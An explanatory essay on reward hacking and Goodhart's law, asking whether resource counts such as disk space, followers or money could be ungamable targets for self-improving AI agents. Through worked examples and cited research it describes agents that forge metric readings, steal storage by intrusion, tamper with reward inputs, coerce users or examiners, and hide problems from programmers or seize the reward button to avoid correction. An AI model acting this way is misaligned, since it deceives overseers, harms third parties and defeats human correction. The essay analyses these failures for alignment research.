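# Can any objective be made ungamable? Resource totals and counts as targets for self-improving agents

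## What does it mean to game a metric?

A metric is a number that people use to judge how well something is going, such as a school's exam results, a company's revenue or an account's followers. Gaming a metric means raising the number without advancing the purpose behind it. The practice is much older than computing, but it has become a central problem in artificial intelligence because most modern AI systems learn at least part of their behaviour through a process that repeatedly pushes some number up. This process favours behaviour that raises the number, even when that behaviour doesn't serve the purpose.

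One response is to look for a number that nothing can game. The usual candidates are concrete quantities in the world, such as the disk space an AI system holds, the followers it attracts, or the money it earns. Judging this idea requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error.

An agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a game, a computer or the world at large. It receives a numerical reward for these actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

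The reward is meant to serve a goal, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Often nobody can measure the goal, or it is achieved too rarely for an agent to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. The score is a proxy, a metric that stands in for a goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there instead of pursuing the amulet.

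Optimisation pressure is how hard a search or training process drives a metric up, measured for example by the number of options it tries. The process need not find the best possible policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts a search as optimisation if it produces a sequence of policies and tends to move towards higher reward. A self-improving agent applies this pressure to itself by changing its own code, training or tools, measuring again, and keeping the changes that raised its metric.

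### Three ways to ten terabytes

Suppose a laboratory needs room for its experimental data and scores an agent on disk space. Once a day, a script looks up the capacities of all the drives attached to the agent's machine and adds them up. On Monday the reading is 1 terabyte (TB). The laboratory runs three versions of the agent separately, and by Friday each has raised its reading to 10 TB.

The buyer orders nine 1 TB drives and has a technician plug them in. The forger alters the file system, the software that keeps track of what is on a drive, so that the original 1 TB drive shows a capacity of 10 TB. The intruder breaks into other people's computers and attaches 9 TB of their storage over the network.

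| | Reading: what the script returns | Total: storage the agent controls | Goal: storage the laboratory can rightfully use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 10 TB | 10 TB | 10 TB |
| Forger | 10 TB | 1 TB | 1 TB |
| Intruder | 10 TB | 10 TB | 1 TB |

A training process that receives only the reading will reinforce all three policies equally. If it also favours speed, it will reinforce the forger most, because changing a line of code takes less time than waiting for drives to be delivered.

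Two different gaps are at work here. The reading is the value that the counter reports, and the total is the real quantity it exists to count. The forger opened a gap between reading and total. The intruder opened one between total and goal: the storage exists, the agent controls it, and an honest recount would give the same figure, but the laboratory never wanted stolen space. Since this goal happens to come in terabytes, the two gaps simply add up:

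reading − goal = (reading − total) + (total − goal)

For the forger that is 9 = 9 + 0, and for the intruder 9 = 0 + 9.

Writers on AI often work with the sum alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a single "proxy gap" between the true objective and the proxy reward. It explains this gap as a kind of compression, in which an evaluator reduces a rich set of wishes to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same mark. This explains well how three such different agents all score 10, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about them. For example, a laboratory can expose the forger by writing 10 TB of data to the drives and trying to read it back, but the intruder passes that test.

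Students of government know both gaps well. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska distinguish the true value of spending in a category from the reported value, and expect the two to agree as long as nobody gains by misreporting. This is the gap between reading and total. They also retell a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, that illustrates the gap between total and goal. Planners set a nail factory's annual target in tons, and the factory really does produce that tonnage, but as a single enormous nail. Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" only for conduct that stops short of clear illegality and outright fabrication, which would exclude both the forger and the intruder. In AI, the word also covers forgery and theft, as long as the metric rises and the goal gets no nearer.

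"Disk space" has at least three meanings, which the discussion so far has not separated. Free space is what remains for new files, and an agent can increase it by deleting the data the laboratory wanted the space for. Installed capacity goes up when someone plugs in a drive, even if nobody ever writes a file to it. Controlled storage includes whatever the agent rents, borrows or steals. The choice of meaning also determines which gap an exploit falls into. If the total is storage installed in the laboratory's own machines, the intruder's total is still 1 TB, and its reading of 10 TB is false in the same way as the forger's.

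Hood and Piotrowska trace much of the gaming of spending figures to this kind of ambiguity. Officials describe categories in ordinary language, which leaves room to move an item from an awkward category to a flattering one. Writing the definition in code, as the laboratory did with its script, settles which number gets computed, but that number may still not be the one the laboratory cares about.

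### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, the general observation that metrics become unreliable under pressure, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It comes from his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in the volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Writing about control of the money supply, Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *‘Improving ratings’*, was about the auditing of British universities.

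Neither sentence mentions cheating or gives a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its set-up, a regulator (here, the laboratory) has a goal but can act only on a metric, so it selects the states of the world in which the metric exceeds some threshold. The way this goes wrong depends on how the metric is related to the goal.

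In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. Suppose the laboratory tests a thousand candidate agents. Their true storage is normally distributed around 5 TB with a standard deviation of 1 TB, and the script's random error is normally distributed with the same spread. An agent with a reading of 8 TB then has 6.5 TB on average, because half of its 3 TB lead over the mean is storage and half is luck. In general, the real share of the lead is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. Picking the highest reading is still sensible here, but the winner will probably have less storage than its reading. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

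In extremal Goodhart, a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails far outside it. Up to some tens of terabytes, every extra drive lets the laboratory keep more of its data. At a million terabytes, the drives have used up the budget for experiments, and there is no new data to keep. The measuring instrument can fail in the same way, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change comes abruptly as a system scales up, and data from the ordinary range may contain no sign of it.

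In the causal variant, the metric and the goal are correlated because both depend on something else. Good posts, for example, bring an account both followers and influence. An agent that buys followers, as people do, raises the count without improving the posts or gaining influence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a parallel case from language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a learned reward may come to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The crudest causal failure is to set the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades and the forger does by editing the file system.

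The last type is adversarial Goodhart, in which another party with its own aims exploits the metric. A crooked dealer who learns that the agent buys by reported capacity can ship 1 TB drives with firmware that reports 10 TB. The agent may follow its buying rules exactly and still record a false total. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects in this type, named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. They model a person who responds to such a bounty as having a new goal, equal to the old one plus the regulator's metric. This nearly describes training an agent on a reward, and in that case the policy itself manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets that possibility aside on the ground that the models in its experiments were too weak to do this,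 and warns that its results may stop holding once models are strong enough.

The variants often occur together, and the same exploit can fit more than one. The forger is a causal failure if the agent is seen as the laboratory's instrument, and an adversarial one if it is seen as having aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much any variant matters depends on how much optimising power is directed at the proxy, which is why they consider the subject especially important for AI.

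### Reward hacking and reward tampering

When a trained or optimised AI system games a metric, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is at fault, and the remedy is to reward something else. In the second, the environment has a bug or a missing constraint, and the remedy is to fix the environment. They call the boundary fuzzy, and the intruder fits both groups, because the laboratory could stop it either by counting only its own drives or by cutting the agent off from the network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that a single pooled rate of "reward hacking" means little, because the term covers mechanisms as different as exploiting a learned reward and manipulating the software in which a test runs.

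Reward tampering is narrower. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the observed reward. It can change the reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a number), change the feedback that trains that function, or feed the function false information. The paper's hypothetical examples of false information include a self-driving car that finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving, and a diamond-collecting agent that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

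In the laboratory, an agent that rewrote the scoring script to return 10 regardless of what the drives held would be changing the reward function. The forger falsified the capacity that the script looks up, which is false input, and left the script itself unchanged. The intruder tampered with neither the script nor its input, but it is still a reward hacker.

This division is not quite clean. Skalse and colleagues, who study when a proxy is "unhackable" (raising it can never lower the true objective), treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided that the effects show up in the state of the world it scores. For example, a script that also checked the file system for alterations could give the forger zero. On this view,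 the forger merely found one more state that the designer forgot to penalise.

Some cases are borderline. Suppose an agent turns on compression, and the file system then reports 10 TB of capacity on a 1 TB drive. That figure may be accurate for repetitive text logs, but it will be badly wrong for video, which is usually compressed already. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether the agent has pushed the relation between the observation and the relevant facts beyond its intended range of variation. This is a reasonable test, but it depends on what the laboratory intended, and the laboratory may never have thought about compression.

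Tampering matters more in an agent that improves itself, because the agent keeps its modifications and later versions inherit them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such failures can therefore accumulate from one cycle to the next, whereas an ordinary agent's cheating might end with the task. If the forger's file system multiplies every capacity by ten, a later version that honestly adds a 1 TB drive raises its total from 1 TB to 2 TB but its reading from 10 TB to 20 TB, so it gets credit for ten times the storage it added.

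## Why would disk space, followers or money seem impossible to game?

The forger and the intruder each reached 10 TB without giving the laboratory any more storage it could rightfully use. Someone who believes in hard numbers could answer that the laboratory counted badly. If it had counted only drives in its own racks, and tested them by writing data and reading it back, an agent would have needed 10 TB of working drives in those racks to score 10. People who hold this view hope that a careful count of something real can't be gamed, so that a self-improving agent could pursue the number for years and grow more capable as it did.

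### No judge to impress

Many AI systems learn from a judge, either a person or a model that imitates people's choices, that compares two answers and picks the better one. The agent can then raise its score by impressing the judge, even if the answer is bad. Disk space seems impossible to game this way, because a drive either returns the data stored on it or doesn't. Money is similar, because a balance can buy things whatever anyone thinks of the agent that earned it. Followers fit less well, because each one is a person's decision, but those people don't work for the laboratory and haven't been asked to grade the agent.

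A prominent argument for rewards of this kind is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They object to human prejudgement, their term for an expert deciding whether an agent's action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. A grounded reward instead measures those consequences. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while a user who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. People can therefore still supply the reward, as long as they report on a result.

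Silver and Sutton hold that prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its rater undervalues. Suppose an agent proposes an unusually strong alloy that looks wrong to every metallurgist. The experts would mark it down and training would discourage it, whereas a strength test would reward it. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can go far beyond its human examples when the signal is reliable. It is weaker evidence about agents trained on likes or income, because a proof checker is far stricter than a market or an audience.

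The chapter nevertheless treats suitable signals as plentiful. It lists many, including profit, sales, visits, likes, income, exam results, error rates and energy consumption. Disk space and followers aren't on the list, although follower counts are similar to likes and visits. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the idea, and *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's reported first funding round at around one billion dollars.

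### A number that keeps guiding learning

An agent that learns by trial and error needs some attempts to score better than others. If ten versions of an agent all get 100 out of 100 on a test, the test can't show which is better, and the agent stops learning from it. Storage has no maximum score, so the ten versions might hold 10, 12 or 15 TB, and the best version next month might hold 40 TB.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that fixed tests also become less reliable because developers' training data soon includes the questions, and a high score may then reflect memory. Nof1, a company that studies AI in financial markets, proposes testing models in live competition instead. Future prices aren't in any training data, and rival traders adapt to any method that works.

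Unlike a win in NetHack, a resource count also rewards small steps. Each extra drive raises the storage count, so the agent gets feedback from the start and can keep getting it indefinitely. This argument assumes that the ten-thousandth terabyte still reflects useful skill, as the first few did.

### Gathering things as an education

Storage, computing power and money are useful for many purposes, so the skills needed to gather them should be too. To add storage honestly, an agent might have to compare suppliers, negotiate prices, diagnose faulty hardware and earn the money to pay for everything. By this argument, the laboratory could train the agent to acquire storage and then give the agent other tasks.

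Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, take this much further. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To minimise hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead would-be thieves. Nobody has to reward perception, memory and social skill separately, because a squirrel needs all of them to eat well in its environment.

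They also suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter, which is close to an argument for using a pure count. In their example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. Pebbles are nearly worthless, but to collect very many of them an agent may need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. Silver and Sutton repeat the point more cautiously, writing that "there is an argument" that one grounded signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough for broad ability.

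Games are the best evidence for this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward it learned openings, the balance of influence and territory in Go, and king safety in chess, though nobody had rewarded these directly. But the rules of a game define winning, so the usual gap between the total and the goal hardly arises.

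Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success, the criterion of natural selection, as one possible reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. If it did, a simple criterion in a rich enough world has produced general intelligence at least once. But evolution had no designer, so it can't show that a simple criterion produces what a designer wants.

Critics doubt even the claim about ability. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complains that the hypothesis rests on repeated assertion and on observed abilities merely being consistent with reward. His complaint seems fair for the squirrel, because the theorists proposed its reward after its abilities were known, but it is less fair for AlphaZero, because the researchers set the reward before the abilities developed.

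The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more practical difficulty in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He considers how to design the brain of a bird that must learn to sing but also has to spend time finding food. If the bird is rewarded for singing well, a beginner would earn the least from practising, even though it needs practice the most. A bird with perfect foresight would practise anyway for the sake of its later songs, but a real learner may go and look for worms instead. An agent rewarded for storage might likewise neglect skills that would increase its storage only after years. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that it would learn them, since they offer no theoretical bound on how much experience an agent would need and call their claim about powerful learners a conjecture.

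### Money as a test of ability

Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, has proposed money as a measure of what AI can do. In the original Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. In Suleyman's "modern Turing test", an AI is given $100,000 and must make $1 million. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI must devise an original product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and put the item on sale. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes the aim as detecting "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with minimal human help.

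The prescribed steps matter because fraud or a lucky bet can also turn $100,000 into $1 million. Fraud is a familiar way to game a metric, but luck is easier to overlook because the money is real and nobody has cheated.

Nof1's trading contest, Alpha Arena, shows how much luck can affect trading results. In late 2025 it gave each competing language model $10,000 to trade six crypto assets, with a decision every three minutes. *Zero alpha* (2025), an analysis of the results, describes such a contest as attractive because the environment keeps changing, the outcome is easy to measure, and cheating looks impossible. Around 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. The analysis simulated a trader that made random decisions on the same assets, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. This trader did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. By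 the end of the contest, DeepSeek and Qwen had made only small gains, and every other model had lost money.

Selection makes this worse. If each random trader has a 10% chance of matching the leader, the chance that at least one of six independent traders does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A laboratory that kept the most profitable of six agents after such a short contest could easily keep one that trades at random. This is regressional Goodhart, even though the bank balance is accurate. Because profit is a noisy measure of skill, the remedy is a longer trial or many more independent bets rather than a better audit of the accounts.

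### Learning a skill and serving a goal

The case for hard numbers mixes the claim that chasing a number will make an agent competent with the claim that such an agent will do what people want. Most of the arguments above support the first claim, but readers can easily come away believing the second.

The three storage agents illustrate the difference. The buyer learns to obtain drives, which serves the laboratory. The intruder learns a lot about computer security, perhaps more than the buyer learns about anything, but the laboratory does not want the storage it obtains. The forger learns to edit one figure. It can then enter 10 million TB as easily as 10 TB, so it learns nothing more from pursuing the metric unless someone guards the counter well enough to make forgery difficult.

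An agent can keep becoming more competent by optimizing a metric as long as the measured number tracks the actual total. For the agent to produce what people want, the total must also track their goal. Careful counting, which people who trust hard numbers propose, mainly addresses the first requirement.

The pebble example has the same ambiguity. Silver and colleagues include quarrying and shaping new pebbles among the impressive things a pebble collector might learn. This would be excellent evidence of intelligence, but anyone who wanted pebbles from the beach would call it gaming. Silver and colleagues also suggest that how intelligent an agent becomes may often be "orthogonal" to its goal, meaning that many different rewards could produce similar abilities. If so, an agent's growing competence is very weak evidence that its reward was a good one.

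Silver and Sutton see the problem. They concede that pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to give people an AI they can steer towards whatever they want, and they sketch a scheme with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and puts out a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine three measurements, in the simplest case as a weighted sum:

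reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise this reward with the current weights. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied with the result. Suppose the agent discovers that it can add 3,000 steps a day by urging the user to walk at midnight. Steps rise, sleep falls and the user complains. The network then gives more weight to sleep, so urging midnight walks no longer increases the reward.

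In this scheme, a modest amount of human feedback directs a large amount of learning from measurements. This means relying on a human judge again, although one who reports on consequences. Silver and Sutton compare the scheme to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system, and add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They argue that people can correct a grounded reward, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing can game it.

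### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience. He denies that the two-level scheme would make such an AI safe, and explains how a capable agent could exploit each of the proposed signals.

If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, so the reading exceeds the number of steps the user took. Guarding the tracker prevents this, but the agent could still force the user to exercise without end, and then every step would be genuine. If the reward is a Spanish exam result, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward is the user's satisfaction, an agent with enough power over the user can extract favourable feedback.

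This last exploit targets the upper level of the scheme, which Byrnes pictures as a small learning system that sets the weights on, say, a hundred signals. He admits that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. He calls the space of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible setting of the weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

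Whether a correction works depends largely on how powerful the agent is. A fitness app can't imprison anyone, and the midnight-walk correction would probably work for a system at that level. Byrnes accepts this. He describes a "usual agent debugging loop", in which programmers train an agent, see it misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. His example is a boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* that spun in circles, on fire, collecting points. Programmers could redirect it by rewarding progress along the course. He expects this loop to keep working, and to keep producing profitable systems, until an agent can plan well enough to treat the programmers' corrections as another obstacle.

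Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice problems and change the reward in time. They also suggest that slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, may naturally slow AI self-improvement. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable agent would hide problems until people could no longer correct them. Neither side claims to have a signal that such an agent couldn't game, so they disagree about whether people can correct problems in time.

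Byrnes raises another problem, which would remain even with a perfect metric. The agents he has in mind choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and this estimate can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. He compares this to a person whose learned values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though it would trigger their brain's reward. Some people with an alcohol problem go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. An agent trained on an accurate count of storage might similarly come to value something other than storage.

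### Does Goodhart's law also limit ability?

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter argued that gaming would hold back capabilities as well as alignment. The commenter imagined a company that sets a million AI researchers to automate their own work. They learn to write papers that look good but whose methods fail, and code that earns reward but doesn't run properly. Patches don't last, every benchmark loses its meaning, and progress stops until someone solves the gaming problem. On this view, developers would have to learn to specify what they want before they could build extremely capable systems, and that knowledge would help with alignment.

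Byrnes replied that developers can wait to see whether the paper or the code works before they give a reward. If nothing else, he wrote, they can tie the reward function to whether "the AIs are actually making money". The commenter objected that this was just as easy to describe and as hard to carry out as the alignment plans Byrnes had been criticising.

Byrnes then gave a concrete version, in which he would hand an AI $100,000 and press a reward button only if he could later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, he would wait a year before pressing the button and check for law-breaking or any other "funny business", with himself as the sole judge of what counted. The stake is the same as Suleyman's, but the target is a thousand times higher. The year of checking is the more important difference. An AI judged on the balance alone would be rewarded for a successful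 fraud, and a person's verdict on the consequences is meant to prevent that.

The commenter thought that human grading would be slow and expensive, and that it would limit AI to what a human expert could evaluate, which is close to Silver and Sutton's complaint about prejudgement. Byrnes answered that people can judge many results without understanding how anyone produced them. For example, they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The drawback is that rewards become rare. An agent might work for years for a single press of the button, and a learner like the ones that made no progress in NetHack would fail under those conditions. Byrnes expects developers to solve this problem on the way to general AI, because an AI that can't learn from rare rewards wouldn't be general.

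This exchange supports the competence claim better than the other one does. If a company rewards an agent only after withdrawing and checking the money, the agent can't easily earn the reward with worthless work, and the company can get highly capable agents without having solved alignment. Byrnes says this works only until an agent can seize the button. He also thinks it fails for alignment research, where the agent would learn to produce whatever convinces the person holding the button, and experts already disagree about which arguments are sound. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how many important tasks are like the bank withdrawal, where someone who couldn't have done the work can still tell whether it succeeded.

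## Is there any proxy that can never be gamed?

Byrnes attacked the proposed signals one at a time: the step tracker, the exam, the user's satisfaction. Such examples can't prove that no ungamable proxy exists, because someone may still think of a better one. Several groups of researchers have therefore defined goals, proxies and agents mathematically and tried to prove general results. Most of their theorems are evidence against an ungamable proxy, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real laboratory.

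### Two rewards that never disagree

Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no switch from one of the agent's policies to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

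Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, making the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because a policy with a higher proxy score never has a lower true reward. It earns at least one more point from the attic and bedroom, and it can lose at most one point by skipping the kitchen.

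If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], and the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

A proxy can also ignore differences in value between rooms instead of leaving rooms out. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

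"Unhackable" is a weaker condition than "ungamable", because an unhackable proxy can still rise while the true reward stays the same. Suppose the storage agent can do nothing (reading 1 TB, usable storage 1 TB), buy drives (10 TB and 10 TB) or forge the reading (10 TB and 1 TB). Forging gives a higher reading than doing nothing, with the same usable storage. It gives the same reading as buying drives, with less usable storage. The reading and usable storage never rank two options in opposite orders, so the pair is formally unhackable, even though forging is plainly gaming the metric. If the agent can forge a reading of 11 TB instead, forging gives a higher reading than buying drives but a tenth of the usable storage, so the pair is hackable.

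### Why randomness breaks the guarantee

The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward are a safe pair for the eight policies in which the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but the pair becomes hackable once the robot can clean each room with some probability. If the robot starts at 0.5 for all three rooms, it earns 1.0 on the proxy and a true reward of 1.5. If it then raises the attic to 0.6 and cuts the kitchen to 0.3, the proxy goes up to 1.1 and the true reward goes down to 1.4.

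Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that picks actions with chosen probabilities, every proxy can be gamed except in two trivial cases. In the first, either the proxy or the true reward is constant, so it gives all policies the same value. In the second, the two rewards rank all policies in exactly the same order.

The proof relies on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The policy's expected reward is then a weighted sum:

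J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × visits(s, a)

This makes reward linear in visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, all policies with the same reward lie on a flat surface. With two coordinates, the surface is a straight line.

Two lines pass through each policy's point, one joining policies with the same proxy reward and one joining policies with the same true reward. If the lines cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy reward is higher and the true reward is lower. An agent that can randomise freely can adjust its visit counts slightly in any direction, so it has a policy in that wedge, and the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair can be safe only if the lines coincide. Because both rewards are linear in the visit counts, lines that coincide at one point are parallel everywhere, so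 the rewards in a safe pair rank all policies identically.

The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training should discard the bad ones. It applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, however small, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

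With a finite list of policies, by contrast, some non-constant proxy is unhackable without copying the true ranking, as long as at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. If the true reward is gradually changed into its opposite, every ranking must eventually reverse, and just before the first reversal there is a tie. The reward at that tie contradicts none of the original rankings. In the robot's case, as the kitchen's weight falls from 1, the proxy is still safe at 0.5. At 0 the robot is indifferent to the kitchen, and at −0.1 it gains by leaving the kitchen dirty, so [1, 1, 0] is the last safe proxy on this path.

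This doesn't help a designer much, because finding where the path becomes unsafe requires knowing the true ranking. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can write down such a ranking for a general-purpose AI, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases open. A designer who could write it down could train the agent on it directly, without a proxy.

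### New abilities can make a safe pair unsafe

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a pair of reward functions is hackable depends on which policies are available to the agent. They don't discuss self-improvement, but an agent that improves itself acquires new policies, so a pair that was unhackable may become hackable.

Suppose the cleaning robot, with its eight policies and the safe proxy [1, 1, 0], learns a ninth policy of pushing dirt from the attic and the bedroom down a chute into the kitchen. The upper rooms are clean, so the proxy score is 2, but the owner counts the filthy kitchen as −3, so the true reward is −1. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from that policy to the chute raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward, so the ninth policy makes the pair hackable even though neither reward function has changed.

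An agent that gains new options while keeping its old ones can turn a safe pair into a hackable one, but it can't make a hackable pair safe, because the two policies that made it hackable are still available. A laboratory that had checked its storage metric against everything the agent could do would therefore have to check again after every upgrade. Even the first check would be difficult, because agents built on neural networks usually choose actions with probabilities that training adjusts smoothly, which makes them more like the infinite case than the robot with eight options.

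### How strict is too strict?

Under this definition, a loss of 0.1 points makes a pair hackable just as a catastrophe does. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it also counts harmless disagreements. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might, in principle, have a policy available that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but the disagreement is harmless because the agent would never have found the policy in training.

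A proxy that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses for part of its analysis. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the way the robot cleans now. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

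Suppose the robot now cleans each room half the time, for a true reward of 1.5. Maximising [1, 1, 0] makes it clean the attic and bedroom every time, which is worth at least 2, so this proxy passes. Maximising [1, 0, 0] fails because it may leave only the attic clean, which is worth 1. This test seems closer to what people usually mean by a harmful proxy, but the result depends on how well the robot already cleans. If it cleans every room nine times out of ten, it earns 2.7, and even [1, 1, 0] fails, because the maximising policy may stop cleaning the kitchen and reduce the true reward to 2.

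### What omitted features can cost

How much harm a proxy can cause depends on what it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where a person values several attributes, but the agent's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

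Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

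| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises as well at first, so someone who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the minimum of 0 limits the damage. If a rule kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the site would finish with a utility of about 19.7, higher than at the start. An incomplete proxy can therefore be useful when something else protects the attributes it omits.

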